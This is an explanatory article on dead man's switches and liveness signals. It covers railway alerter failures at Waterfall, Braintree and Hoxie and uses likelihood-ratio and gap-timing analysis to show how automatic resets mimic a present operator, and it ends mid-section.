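# Liveness signals: when automation is mistaken for a living operator

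## What signals of presence are and how machines use them

A dead man's switch is a control that stops a machine, or sets off some other action, when the person operating it lets go. London's underground trains had an early one. To start the train, the driver pressed down a knob on the starting lever, and he had to hold it down while the train moved. If his hand relaxed, a strong spring immediately pushed the knob up and the brakes came on along the whole train. The Lyttelton Times (1920), a New Zealand newspaper, passed on this account from a writer in *The Times*, who supposed that the device was called the "dead man" because it acted if the driver died or fainted at his post.

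The pressed knob is a liveness signal, an event that a system takes as evidence that its operator is present and able to act. The operator is usually a person, but it can be a program, as with watchdog timers that restart a computer when its software stops signaling. Lawn mowers stop their blades when the user releases a bar, some cars check for a hand on the steering wheel, and online services check for sign-ins. These systems share a weakness because they detect only the signal, which something other than the operator may be able to produce.

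Railways adopted the held control when crews shrank, to replace the safeguard that a second crew member had provided by being present. On a steam locomotive, the fireman could almost always stop the train if the driver fell ill. How It Works' *What is the dead man's handle?* explains that electric trains needed no fireman, so the driver worked alone in the cab. Similarly, the Birney streetcar, introduced in the United States in 1915, let one motorman do the work of a motorman and a conductor. *Dead Man's Switch*, a post on the blog Distributed Decryption of Security, links the held handle on that car to the worry that he might fall asleep or die.

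### The four parts of a presence check

Any presence check has a source, a sensor, a timer and a response. The source is the operator's act, which the sensor turns into a signal. The timer measures the time since the last signal and resets when a new one arrives. If no signal arrives within a set limit, called the timeout, the check triggers its response, such as an alarm, a brake, a restart or the release of a document.

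On the London train, the driver's hand was the source and the sprung knob was the sensor. The timeout was almost zero, and the response was to brake. Google's Inactive Account Manager, a tool that passes on a person's data after death or long inactivity, has the same four parts on a very different scale. The source is the owner's use of the account. Records take the place of a sensor, and Google's *About Inactive Account Manager* lists sign-ins, recent activity, use of Gmail and check-ins from Android devices. The owner chooses the timeout. When it runs out, the response is to notify up to ten people and let them download the data the owner chose for them.

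### Held, repeated and inferred signals

A control that the operator must hold is the quickest way to detect a loss of presence, which matters on a railway, where a lone driver may collapse at speed. However, the sensor cannot distinguish a capable driver from anything else that presses equally hard.

On 31 January 2003 a passenger train from Sydney to Port Kembla overturned on a curve south of Waterfall station, killing the driver and six passengers. It was travelling at about 117 km/h where the limit was 60. The driver had to keep a foot pedal in a middle position, because too much or too little pressure would apply the brakes, or use a twist-grip on the power handle instead. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, the official investigation report, the driver had very probably become incapacitated soon after leaving the station, and the train kept accelerating at full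 power.

The driver weighed about 118 kg. Investigators had volunteers of his height and weight feign collapse in a simulator. When both feet were forward on the pedal, the weight of the volunteers' legs alone held it in the middle position, and trials on a moving train gave the same result. Measurements on this train and five others help explain why. Setting the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons, but it then stayed set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons. Research Data Australia records that a separate commission of inquiry also found that the pedal stayed in the set position after the driver collapsed, preventing emergency braking.

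A slumped body can hold a pedal down but cannot release it and press it again on schedule, so some controls require the operator to do this at intervals. Drivers at the Austrian freight company Rail Cargo Group stand on a pedal and briefly release it every 30 seconds, according to the company's *Safety driving circuit or the dead man's handle*. Other railways use an alerter, also called a vigilance system, which responds if the driver does nothing for a set time. According to the NSW Ministry's report, it usually shows a light, then makes a sound, then applies the brakes.

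A vigilance system takes time to react when a driver stops responding. At Waterfall, about 68 seconds passed between the driver's last probable act, setting full power, and the signal investigators used to time the run. Only vigilance systems that adjust to the train's speed and the driver's tasks could complete their cycle in under 60 seconds. A study for the commission concluded that a vigilance system like the one on some other trains in the state would have prevented the accident. The investigators still did not accept vigilance control as a complete substitute for a control the driver must hold, because on another stretch of line a train might overturn in less time than the shortest cycle.

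The remaining design infers presence from ordinary work. Railway News' *The Ultimate Safety Net*, a trade guide, describes systems in which any use of the throttle, brake or horn resets the timer, so a driver who is busy driving never sees a prompt. Google's tool has the same advantage, because nobody has to press a button every month to prove they are alive. But the design requires that only the operator can produce the events that reset the timer. Designers choose those events because they are part of the job, which doesn't guarantee that only the operator can produce them. After a collision at Hoxie, Arkansas, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that some inputs reset an alerter without necessarily showing that the crew were still engaged, as Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Issues Urgent Safety Recommendations to Ensure Alertness Devices Work as Intended* (2015)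 reported.

### What a signal may show

"Present" can mean that someone is there, is alive, is awake, is attending to the task, or is the authorised person. For a driver in a cab, the first four build on one another, since a driver who is attending must be awake and therefore alive. But a signal can establish one of these facts without establishing the next. Authorisation is separate from the other four, since whether someone is authorised doesn't depend on whether they are awake.

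A fastened seatbelt shows at most that a body is in the seat. Delegates discussing UN rules for cars that steer themselves made a similar distinction, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects documents on vehicle regulation. The minutes record a proposal to check a driver's availability by seat or belt and to check the driver's activity separately. The activity check would have run every 15 minutes and counted any action, even adjusting the air conditioning. An action is better evidence than a belt, but one touch of a dial is little evidence of what the driver did for the rest of the 15 minutes.

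Wakefulness is harder to establish. Locomotive engineers can answer an alerter while dozing. NTSB's *R-99-53*, a 1999 letter of safety recommendations, reports that the US railway regulator began research on a retrofit to prevent this, but the contractor withdrew for lack of a market. Part of the difficulty is that drowsiness has no single marker, only many signs that characterise it collectively but not uniquely, according to Aboukhalil's MIT thesis, *Systems Approach to the Design of Locomotive Fatigue Management Technologies* (2006). The European Union's rules on drowsiness warnings for cars accept that such systems judge the driver indirectly, for instance from steering patterns. The rules therefore ask manufacturers for trials with human participants, since no programmable machine could test the systems fully.

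A held pedal does not show that the driver is paying attention, because a daydreaming driver can hold it as steadily as an alert one. Documents on the Waterfall train's pedal indicate that its designers did not intend it to guard against lapses of attention. According to the *Times* writer of 1920, concentrating on the job could even interrupt the signal, because a driver busy thinking about gradients, curves and signals was apt to forget the knob and let it up.

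Turning a knob does not show that the operator is authorised, because anyone can turn it. A password sign-in is better evidence of identity, but anyone who has the password can enter it, and so can a program that stores it.

### False presence and false absence

A presence check can be wrong in two ways. In a false absence, the check reports no operator when one is there and able to act. In a false presence, it reports that an operator is present when the operator is absent or unable to act.

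False absences are hard to miss. During a railway strike shortly before the 1920 article, more than one volunteer driver let the London knob up by mistake. The train stopped with a jerk that threw people out of their seats, and it could not start again until the pumps had restored the air pressure. Designers hear about such errors, and the obvious remedy is to make the signal easier to keep up. How It Works describes the spring under such a knob as weak enough to hold down without effort. But a weaker spring also makes it easier for something other than a hand to hold the knob down. Aboukhalil found a similar trade-off in simulations that combined an eyelid monitor with a monitor of the driver's activity. Requiring both to indicate drowsiness before the alarm sounded cut false alarms by a factor of about ten, but the system missed a few percent more of the cases it should have caught.

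False presence usually gives no warning because the check acts only when signals stop. Any signal restarts the timer, whatever produced it, so no light comes on, no buzzer sounds and the brakes stay off. A log of the signals shows an ordinary series of resets.

On 10 December 2015, the driver of a Boston subway train at Braintree station wanted both hands free to put on his gloves, so he wrapped the cab microphone cord round the power handle, which a driver must normally keep pressed down. The handle was at full power. A signal fault then held the train just outside the station, and the control centre gave him permission to bypass the signal system. The bypass switch was outside, on the front of the train. He climbed down without removing the cord or setting the hand brake. When he turned the switch, the train left without him, carrying 50 passengers at up to 25 mph.

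The dead-man device gave no alarm. According to *Final Report #A15-367* (2016) by the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the subway, the injured driver went back about 750 feet to the station and told an inspector, who called the control centre. Dispatchers told the train ahead to keep going without stopping, and they cut the power to the track. The runaway coasted to a halt some 5.5 miles from where it had started. Engineers who tested the device afterwards found that it worked as designed. It needed 3.5 to 5 pounds of downward force, which the cord had supplied.

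A weakness can also persist when the device gives no sign of it. In 1988, when the type of train involved in the Waterfall accident entered service, an instructor warned that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal. The manufacturer at first could not reproduce the effect, then conceded in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver above 115 kg. The pedal was still in use in 2003 with the same weakness. After the accident, investigators examined a random sample of 29 cars. All had wear consistent with a flag stick being wedged against the pedal, although the investigators acknowledged that some maintenance practices might have left the same marks. Drivers had tested the device every day, but only for basic operation. The 90-day inspection, as far as any record shows, consisted of an engineer pressing the pedal with a foot until a light came on.

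### The condition a signal has to meet

Pressing the pedal until the light comes on confirms that if the operator acts, the signal appears. This protects against false absence. Protection against false presence needs the converse: if the signal appears, the operator is there. Put the other way round, that gives the principle for any liveness signal:

*While the operator is absent, no other component, working or faulty, may be able to produce the signal.*

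A device can fully satisfy the first condition and fail the second, as the Boston handle did. In the principle, "absent" includes an operator who is at the controls but unable to act, in which case the operator's own legs count as another component. "Working or faulty" means that checking for defects is not enough, because a part that works exactly as its maker intended can still break the rule. "Able" means that a device violates the principle if another component could send the signal, even if it seldom does. How reliable the signal remains when that happens only occasionally is a matter of probability.

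False signals come from three kinds of source. One is an automatic component that produces the signal in the course of its normal work. Separately from its Inactive Account Manager, for example, Google reserves the right to delete accounts after at least two years of inactivity. AppleInsider's *Google may delete your Gmail account* reports that an account with a subscription to a service such as Google One counts as active under that policy. A subscription is very weak evidence that the customer is alive, because it can renew itself for as long as the card works, though counting it as activity may be a sensible way to treat paying customers.

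An operator can also use an object to give the signal. Examples include the microphone cord, the flag stick, and the elastic bands and bags that, by some accounts, Sydney drivers used on the twist-grip. The motive is usually comfort, and drivers in Sydney had complained of injuries like repetitive strain from the controls. This does no visible harm while the operator stays in the cab, so it can go on for years before someone collapses or steps outside.

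Finally, a hostile impostor produces the signal to deceive. Google asks for a phone number for each trusted contact so that a stranger who gets hold of the notification email cannot download the data. A stranger with the owner's password could instead sign in now and then so that the notification never goes out.

Only the impostor means to deceive, and the automatic component has no intent at all. This difference affects which remedies can work. The day after the Boston incident, the MBTA issued an order reminding staff never to override a safety feature, which might stop another driver with cold hands from doing so. A stronger password may keep out an impostor. Neither measure affects a subscription that renews itself, and the only remedy in that case is to stop counting the renewal as a sign of life.

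## How much a signal says about who sent it

In many systems, another component can occasionally produce the signal, which breaks the rule that only the operator can. The signal may still be useful evidence. If a pedal jams down only once in ten years, a pressed pedal is good evidence of a foot. When a subscription renews automatically every month, a renewal is hardly evidence of a living customer. Probability theory measures this difference with the likelihood ratio.

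### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. Forensic scientists use it to weigh evidence between prosecution and defence. The University of Dundee's *Relative support for competing propositions* explains that a ratio above 1 favours the first hypothesis, a ratio below 1 favours the second, and a ratio of 1 favours neither. For a presence check, the first hypothesis is that the operator is present and the second is that the operator is absent. The observation is that at least one signal arrives within a fixed window, such as the timeout.

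The probability that the operator is there depends on both the likelihood ratio and how probable the operator's presence was before the signal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) states that the odds after seeing the evidence equal the likelihood ratio times the odds before. In its example, a suspect's blood matches a trace that 5% of unrelated people would also match, so the ratio is 1 divided by 0.05, or 20. If the suspect had a 1% chance of being the source before the test, the match raises it to about 17%, far below the 95% that many people would guess.

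Now suppose that an operator who is present gives a signal in the window with probability h. Automation gives one with probability a, independently of the operator. If the operator is absent, only automation can produce a signal, so the chance of one is a. If the operator is present, the window stays silent only when both fail to signal, which has probability (1 − h)(1 − a). The likelihood ratio of a signal is therefore

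[1 − (1 − h)(1 − a)] / a

With h at 0.95, the ratio falls quickly as automation becomes more active:

| Chance that automation signals (a) | Ratio for a signal | Ratio for silence | Chance of silence if the operator is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 950 | 0.05 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | about 95 | 0.05 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 9.55 | 0.05 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.05 | 10% |
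| 1 | 1 | undefined | 0% |

When a is small, the ratio is roughly h divided by a. A designer therefore gains little by getting the operator to signal more reliably. At a = 0.1, raising h from 0.95 to 1 increases the ratio only from 9.55 to 10, whereas cutting a to 0.01 multiplies it by ten.

At a = 1, the signal would have arrived either way, so it carries no information about who sent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case with a ratio of 1. A British court convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two infant sons, who had died in 1996 and 1998. The deaths themselves were not evidence for murder over natural causes, because both boys would have died under either hypothesis. An appeal court later overturned the conviction.

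The ratio also depends on the rival hypothesis. A button press might have a ratio of 950 when the alternative is an empty cab, but barely more than 1 when the alternative is a dozing driver who still answers the buzzer.

A worthless check can look accurate for years because operators are nearly always there. Suppose the driver is absent or incapacitated in one time window out of 10,000. A light wired to stay on would then be right 99.99% of the time, even though it is equally likely to be lit whether or not the driver is there and able to respond (a likelihood ratio of 1). A long record of correct reports therefore shows mainly that drivers are rarely absent or incapacitated.

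### What silence still means

Silence also has a likelihood ratio. A window is silent with probability (1 − h)(1 − a) if the operator is present and 1 − a if the operator is absent. The factor 1 − a cancels, so the ratio is 1 − h, which is 0.05 in the example. Automation was silent in either case, so the ratio depends only on how likely a present operator is to be silent too. Each silent window divides the odds of presence by 20, whether automation signals in one window in a thousand or nine in ten.

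Silence becomes rarer as a rises. An absent operator produces a silent window with probability 1 − a, so at a = 0.99 only one window in a hundred is silent, and at a = 1 none are. An engineer who studies only the alarms would miss this, because the alarms that do sound are as informative as before, and the absences hidden by automation set off no alarm.

A single silence seldom shows that the driver is absent. If the odds of presence start at 9,999 to 1, one silent window lowers them to about 500 to 1, so almost every first silence is a false absence. This is a good reason to sound a warning before braking. If a driver who is present would miss the buzzer only once in a thousand times, and there are no automatic resets, silence after the buzzer has a ratio of 0.001. If the two lapses are also independent, that second silence lowers the odds to about 1 to 2, making absence the likelier explanation.

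### How long an absence goes unnoticed

Automatic resets delay a timer's alarm longer when long gaps between them are rarer. After the operator's last signal, each automatic reset restarts the count, and the timer expires only when no reset arrives for the full timeout.

The same problem arises in traffic engineering. *An Analysis of Pedestrian Queueing* (Weiss, 1963) traces it to data that Adams analysed in 1936. A pedestrian at the kerb waits for a gap between cars long enough to cross. Each car corresponds to a reset, and the safe gap to the timeout.

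Suppose resets arrive at random at an average rate r, meaning that the chance of a reset in the next second is the same whatever has happened before. If the timeout T is divided into many short slices, the chance that it passes without a reset is the product of the chances that each slice stays empty. As the slices shrink, this product approaches e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. With a timeout of 90 seconds and one reset every 30 seconds on average, rT is 3 and the chance is about 5%.

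Each reset begins a new attempt with the same chance of reaching the timeout. An event with a chance of 1 in 20.09 takes 20.09 attempts on average. The last attempt succeeds, so 19.09 fail, and each failed attempt ends in a reset. Since resets come every 30 seconds on average, 19.09 of them take about 573 seconds, or 9.5 minutes. In general, the mean time until the timer expires is

(e^(rT) − 1) / r

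The last step uses an average gap of 30 seconds, although the failed gaps average only about 25.3 seconds because they are all shorter than 90. The total is still correct because the final gap adds a full 90 seconds: 19.09 × 25.3 + 90 ≈ 573.

Cowan (1984), in *Adams' formula revised*, and Jewell (1961), in *Waiting for a Gap in Traffic*, give the formula for a pedestrian waiting to cross. The pedestrian's wait is shorter by exactly T, because the pedestrian steps off at the start of a long enough gap, whereas a timer has to run to the end of it. The version without T subtracted appears in queueing theory, where Ferreira (2025), in *M|D|∞ Queue Busy Period and Busy Cycle Distributions Computational Calculus*, considers customers who arrive at random and each occupy their own server for a fixed time. The system stays busy until that fixed time passes with no new arrival, just as a timer keeps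 running until the timeout passes with no reset.

The delay grows roughly exponentially with the number of resets expected in one timeout. For a timeout of 90 seconds:

| Average time between random resets | Mean time until the timer expires | Chance that it expires after the first 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| No resets | 90 seconds | 100% |
| 90 seconds | 2.6 minutes | 37% |
| 60 seconds | 3.5 minutes | 22% |
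| 30 seconds | 9.5 minutes | 5% |
| 15 seconds | about 100 minutes | 0.25% |
| 10 seconds | 22.5 hours | 0.01% |

Lengthening the timeout has a similar effect. If a designer doubles it to 180 seconds so that drivers get fewer warnings, and resets still come every 30 seconds, the mean delay rises from 9.5 minutes to more than three hours. Halving the original timeout to 45 seconds cuts the delay to under two minutes but gives drivers more frequent warnings.

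Individual delays vary widely. Ferreira's variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 8.4 minutes when the mean is 9.5. In one absence in 20, the alarm comes after the normal 90 seconds, but in about one in ten it takes longer than 20 minutes. Someone who tested the system once and saw a prompt alarm could easily conclude that nothing was wrong.

The spacing of the resets matters as much as their average rate. Cowan objected to Adams' formula because real cars travel in bunches, with longer gaps between the bunches. Bunched resets can help a presence check in the same way. If resets come in nearly simultaneous pairs, an average of one reset per 30 seconds means one pair per minute, and the mean delay drops from 9.5 minutes to 3.5.

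A component that sends a reset every 89 seconds will keep a 90-second timer from ever expiring, although random resets at the same average rate would delay the alarm by little more than a minute. If the period were 91 seconds, the timer would expire within three minutes of the operator's last signal. An automatic train horn that repeats a fixed pattern is also a regular source. In Jewell's analysis, which covers any pattern in which successive gaps are independent, the wait for an alarm grows without limit as the share of gaps long enough to trigger it approaches zero. An engineer therefore needs to know the longest gaps that automation leaves, because the average rate doesn't show whether any are long enough for the timer to expire.

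### Accepting any input or requiring several

Many alerters accept input from any one of several controls. Suppose a check accepts six inputs, and each has a 1% chance of appearing in a window when the operator is absent. If the inputs are independent, the chance that none appears is 0.99⁶, or 94.1%. The other 5.9% of windows contain at least one false reset.

Checking all six controls instead of one means that a busy operator sees far fewer prompts. Suppose a present driver has a 40% chance of using any given control during the window. A check of one control would detect no activity in 59% of the windows in which the driver was there, compared with only 4% for a check of all six. But the likelihood ratio of a signal falls from about 41 to about 16, which may be acceptable.

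The tradeoff becomes much worse if one input is poor. If automation produces one of the six inputs in half of all windows, the chance of a false reset rises to 52% and the ratio drops to about 1.9. The other five inputs can't compensate, because the check accepts the bad one on its own. Recording which control caused each reset would preserve the difference between the inputs, but a timer that only restarts loses that information.

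A stricter design requires the operator to pass several checks. Suppose two independent checks each pass an absent operator 5% of the time and a present one 95% of the time. An absent operator passes both only 0.25% of the time, but a present operator is wrongly judged absent 9.75% of the time, up from 5% with one check. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, derive the same trade-off for combinations of medical tests. Accepting any positive result catches more true cases but also produces more false positives, while requiring all results to be positive reduces both.

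A third check can avoid the trade-off. If any two of the three have to agree, and all three have the error rates above, a present operator passes 99.3% of the time and an absent one 0.7%. Both rates are better than a single check's, but the designer has to pay for the extra sensors and make sure they are independent.

It is hard to make two checks independent. Two switches under one pedal, for example, would both close under the same slumped leg. Böttcher and colleagues show how to find the best and worst cases when the relationship between tests is unknown. If two checks each pass an absent operator 5% of the time, the chance that both do so at once could be anywhere from zero to 5%. At 5%, the second check misses every absence that the first one misses, so it adds no protection.

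Treating repeated results as independent can cause large errors, as medical data show. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) examines repeat stool tests for traces of blood, which doctors use to look for bowel cancer. Among 1,299 people without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time. If the second result had been independent of the first, about 11 of those 129 would have tested positive again, but 63 did, presumably because whatever had caused the first result was often still there. Requiring two positives would therefore have wrongly flagged 4.8% of the 1,299, nearly six times as many as independence predicts.

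The same assumption did harm at Sally Clark's trial. A paediatrician put the chance of one sudden infant death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543, and squared that to get 1 in 73 million for two. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, genes or surroundings may predispose a family to such deaths, which would make a second much less surprising after the first.

### Ten signals from one source

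Repetition can make a weak signal strong if the repeats are independent. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic work, explains that ten independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 10 each are equal to one piece with a ratio of ten billion. Even the ratio of 1.95 from the example with a = 0.5 would grow to nearly 800 over ten windows, provided that automation decided independently in each window whether to signal.

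A machine's signalling function is usually either on, and signals every time, or off, and never signals. Suppose the two are equally likely. If the operator is absent, ten signals in a row have a probability of 0.5, the chance that the function is on. If the operator is present, the run is certain when the function is on and has a probability of 0.95 to the tenth power, about 0.60, when it is off. The average of these is 0.80, so the likelihood ratio for all ten signals together is 1.6.

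Ten signals in a row are thus slightly weaker evidence of a person than the first one alone, because a person working without the function has about a 40% chance of missing at least one of the ten windows. An unbroken run is therefore a little more likely with the function on. A missed window would be much more useful because, in this simple model, it would prove that the function was off and that every other signal in the series came from the operator.

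The general remedy is to treat connected observations as one joint event and ask how probable the whole series is under each hypothesis. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) recommends this for evidence in court, to avoid counting the same information twice. It also describes the opposite case, in which two accounts are stronger evidence together than the sum of their separate values. This can happen when two independent witnesses tell the same unusual story, because liars would be unlikely to invent the same odd details separately. By the same reasoning, an answer that automation could hardly have hit on by chance is stronger evidence of a living operator than another routine reset.

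Research on AI models that combine reports from several sources deals with the same problem. In the formal model of *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), a copy or paraphrase of a report adds no evidence, and if reports from one source always agree, every report after the first adds nothing. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three AI agents that rely on the same model family or tool may provide much less independent information than their three messages suggest. A similar case would be three programs that all report a user as active because they read the same account log.

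### When automation depends on the operator

The ratios so far hold only if automation signals equally often whether or not the operator is there. This will often be false, because much automation exists to take over when the operator does less. Suppose automation signals in 10% of windows while the operator is at work but in 90% when the operator is gone. With h still at 0.95, the ratio for a signal is 0.955 divided by 0.9, or about 1.06. An engineer who measured the automatic signals only during normal work would have used 10% for both cases and calculated a ratio of 9.55.

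Silence also becomes much weaker evidence of absence. Its ratio rises from 0.05 to 0.45, because windows are now seldom silent when the operator is absent. If the operator also signals less when present, the evidence can reverse. With h at 0.5 and the same automation, a signal has a ratio of 0.61, which makes it mild evidence that the operator has left, and silence has a ratio of 4.5, which makes it evidence that the operator is there. A timer that treats every signal as proof of presence would then be wrong about both the direction and the strength of the evidence.

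The rates are seldom known exactly, and a small doubt about the value of a can greatly lower the likelihood ratio. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that automation signals in only one window in a thousand, but allows a 1% chance that some overlooked component signals in every window. Averaged over both possibilities, the chance of a signal from an empty cab is about 1.1%, almost all of it from the overlooked component. The likelihood ratio falls from 950 to about 86. Further work on the known source would hardly raise the ratio, since even eliminating that source would leave it at about 95.

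Principles for forensic evidence from the Isaac Newton Institute, a mathematics research centre in Cambridge, describe the likelihood ratio as simple and effective "when used with care". They recommend that scientists quantify false positive rates where reliable figures exist, and that statisticians include uncertainty about their models. For a presence check, the false positive rate is the chance of a signal when the operator is absent, so measuring it requires trials with the operator away. A calculation that uses only the automation listed in the design documents misses any component nobody thought of. In the example above, such a component produces nine-tenths of the false signals.

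## Train alerters reset by an automatic horn and by a drowsy driver

For about 20 years, 40 American freight locomotives carried an overlooked component of this kind, an automatic horn that restarted the alerter each time it sounded. The alerter was supposed to stop the train if the engineer (train driver) stopped responding. Union Pacific, the railroad that ran these locomotives, modified them after a fatal collision at Hoxie, Arkansas, in 2014.

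### From countdown to brakes

An alerter runs a countdown that restarts whenever the engineer uses certain controls. The US regulation, 49 CFR 229.140 (in the text FindLaw gives as current in January 2025), lists six actions that must restart it. The engineer can move the handle of the throttle, the horn, the dynamic brake (which slows the train with the locomotive's motors) or the automatic brake (which works the air brakes on every car). The engineer can also move the bell switch or press down the handle of the locomotive's own air brake. At least three of the six must work at any given time.

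An alerter must also have a reset button. Engineers on long runs often have little reason to touch the controls, according to *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015), a safety advisory from the US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA).

The countdown in seconds is 2,400 divided by the train's speed in miles per hour, give or take ten seconds. That makes 53 seconds at 45 mph and 40 seconds at 60 mph. In both cases the train covers two-thirds of a mile, so the formula limits how far a train can run without a response from the engineer, whatever its speed. Below 20 mph the countdown stays at about two minutes.

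On the locomotive at Hoxie, the alerter showed warning lights for ten seconds, then added an increasingly intense sound for another ten, as Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Meeting on 2014 Freight Trains' Collision* (2016) reported. If the engineer still did nothing, the alerter cut the power and made a penalty brake application. This empties the air pipe that runs the length of the train, which applies the brakes on every car. A penalty application brakes about as hard as a normal full application, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Main-track train collision and derailment*, an investigation of a 2019 collision in Manitoba. The engineer cannot cancel it. The train has to stop, and the brake handle must then stay in a set position for 60 seconds before the pipe can refill.

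### The horn at Hoxie

American trains must sound two long blasts, a short one and another long one before public road crossings. A horn sequencer produces this pattern automatically. One push of a foot pedal starts the sequencer, which repeats the pattern until someone pushes the pedal again, according to ISHN's *NTSB to railroad industry*.

The engineer directly triggers only the first blast, but the factory wiring on these locomotives restarted the alerter with every blast. The blasts were much less than 53 seconds apart, so the countdown could never finish while the sequencer was on. An engineer who fell asleep after pushing the pedal would still register as active until somebody pushed it again.

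At 2:28 a.m. on 17 August 2014, a southbound Union Pacific freight train hit a northbound one head-on at Hoxie, where two main tracks merge into one. The southbound train had passed a flashing yellow signal, a steady yellow and then a red without slowing down. The collision killed its engineer and conductor and seriously injured both crew members on the other train. About 500 residents had to leave their homes.

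The crash destroyed the event recorder on the leading locomotive, so investigators reconstructed the last minutes from a recorder and a camera on the second one. Someone in the cab started the horn sequencer 4 minutes and 53 seconds before the impact, and it ran for 4 minutes and 6 seconds. During that time the throttle was changed once. After the steady yellow signal, a little over a mile before the collision point, the only other recorded action was a press of the pedal that silenced the horn.

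The Federal Railroad Administration put that push 44 seconds before the impact, although its two figures for the horn imply 47 seconds. Both intervals are shorter than the 53-second countdown, so even a correctly wired alerter could not have sounded between the end of the horn and the crash. If the crew lost any warnings, they lost them while the horn was running.

FRA identified two intervals in which the alerter could have sounded and gone on to brake the train, while the NTSB counted at least three, according to Imboden Live's *Recommendations handed down by NTSB in the wake of the Hoxie train* (2015). The difference may come from how they counted. With a 53-second countdown and one throttle change during the 246 seconds of horn, three or four countdowns would have run out. If each one also had to continue through 20 seconds of warnings, only two or three would fit. A lower speed in the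 first minutes would have lengthened the countdown and reduced the number further. The first alarm matters most because, if nobody had answered it, the train would have braked before a second could sound.

Staff from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) and Union Pacific examined the locomotives and their records and found no mechanical problems, according to FRA's *Accident Investigation Report HQ-2014-10*. The horn and the alerter each worked as designed. The flaw was in the connection between them, which let the automatic horn reset the alerter. FRA confirmed this by testing another locomotive of the same series.

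The crew also failed to answer a radio call. As the southbound train approached Hoxie, a conductor on a work train looked it over in passing and radioed that he saw no problem. He would normally have expected a reply, but none came. The automatic horn could reset the alerter but could not answer the radio, so this silence was better evidence of the crew's condition than anything the alerter registered. But a missing reply has many innocent explanations, and no timer checked for one.

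### Whether an alarm would have helped

The horn disabled the alerter, but FRA wrote that it could not determine whether a working alerter would have prevented the collision. It said only that an alarm could have provided an opportunity to prevent or mitigate the accident. The NTSB's *Railroad Accident Report* lists the horn sequencer as a contributing factor. It also concludes that positive train control, a system that stops a train automatically when the crew ignores a signal, would have prevented the accident.

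A rough calculation suggests that the train had enough room to stop. Suppose the alerter had ignored the automatic blasts and used its 45 mph countdown throughout. If nobody had touched anything after starting the horn, the brakes would have come on after 73 seconds. At worst, the throttle change would have restarted the countdown just before then, delaying the brakes until 146 seconds. That would have left 147 seconds before the impact, in which a train at 45 mph covers about 1.8 miles. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada calculated that the freight train in Manitoba, which was more than twice as heavy, needed about 0.9 miles to stop from 46 mph with its ordinary brakes fully applied. Differences in gradient and brakes, or a lower starting speed, would change these figures, but the margin is large.

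All of this assumes that nobody would have pressed the reset button. Someone did push the horn pedal less than a minute before the crash, which seems to conflict with the NTSB's view that both crew members were asleep. The board's medical officer, Mary Pat McKay, told the board that people can respond automatically without being awake, and compared the push to hitting the snooze button on an alarm clock, according to *NTSB*, an Associated Press report on the hearing.

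This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the case against the horn. A person who can push a horn pedal while asleep can presumably also push a reset button. The horn had also been sounding for four minutes and, if the board is right, had not kept either of them awake. An alarm inside the cab might have worked better because it would have been a new sound, but the evidence from Hoxie doesn't show whether it would have. Because the front recorder was destroyed, FRA could not rule out that the engineer had been resetting the alerter by hand the whole time.

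The two agencies also disagreed about fatigue. FRA concluded that it was not a probable factor for either member of the southbound crew. Its analysis used software that works from an employee's recent work hours and reported sleep, with default values when there is no sleep report. Both crew members had died, so the software presumably used the defaults. The NTSB knew that the engineer had sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, and found that his treatment was inadequate. Union Pacific required employees to disclose only severe cases, and his was moderate. The NTSB's conclusion seems better supported because it is based partly on the engineer's medical condition, which a work schedule wouldn't show.

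If the crew did fall asleep, the length of the horn signal was a clue. An alert engineer would probably silence the horn once the train had passed the crossings, whereas a sleeping one would leave it on. Beyond some point, each further blast made it slightly more likely that nobody was in control, yet it still reset the alerter as if the engineer had responded.

### Sensing the hand instead of the horn

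At the time of the collision, FRA's alerter rules did not yet cover freight locomotives as old as these. The rules applied to new locomotives from June 2013, and since 1 January 2017 they have applied to every controlling locomotive that runs faster than 25 mph.

The rule's wording addresses the fault at Hoxie quite precisely. The countdown restarts when "the operator's horn activation handle" moves, whether or not the horn sounds. The other five entries also name controls rather than their effects, such as the throttle handle rather than engine power and the bell switch rather than the bell. The signal that sounds a horn passes from a hand to a handle, then to a circuit, and finally to the horn. A sequencer joins at the circuit, so a sensor on the handle registers only what moves the handle, while a sensor further down registers both sources without distinguishing between them.

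The rule lists the acts that must restart the alerter's countdown but does not explicitly exclude others. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) nevertheless treats it as prohibiting automatic resets. In its view, a horn sequencer that resets the alerter with every blast violates the rule, because every blast after the first is automatic. Herrmann's *Technical Bulletin MP&E 18-01* gives FRA's enforcement guidance on requiring a manual reset to restart the countdown.

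When FRA issued its advisory in 2015, it knew of no other locomotives with the fault. This was weak evidence that there were none, because the fault produces no symptoms in normal service and had gone unfixed on Union Pacific's locomotives for two decades. FRA therefore recommended that all freight railroads check their locomotives for any system that restarts the countdown without direct action by the engineer. It was particularly concerned about older locomotives and those from smaller manufacturers and rebuilders.

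The rule also requires a test before departure, in which the tester lets the countdown run out and the brakes apply. This shows that an alerter brakes the train when it receives no signals. A locomotive with the Hoxie wiring would pass unless the tester left the horn sequencer running.

### Answering an alarm without waking

A sensor on the handle would have excluded the automatic blasts at Hoxie but would still have registered a pedal pushed by someone half asleep. A collision in Western Australia ten years later gives much better evidence about resets by a drowsy driver, because the driver survived and the recorder worked until impact.

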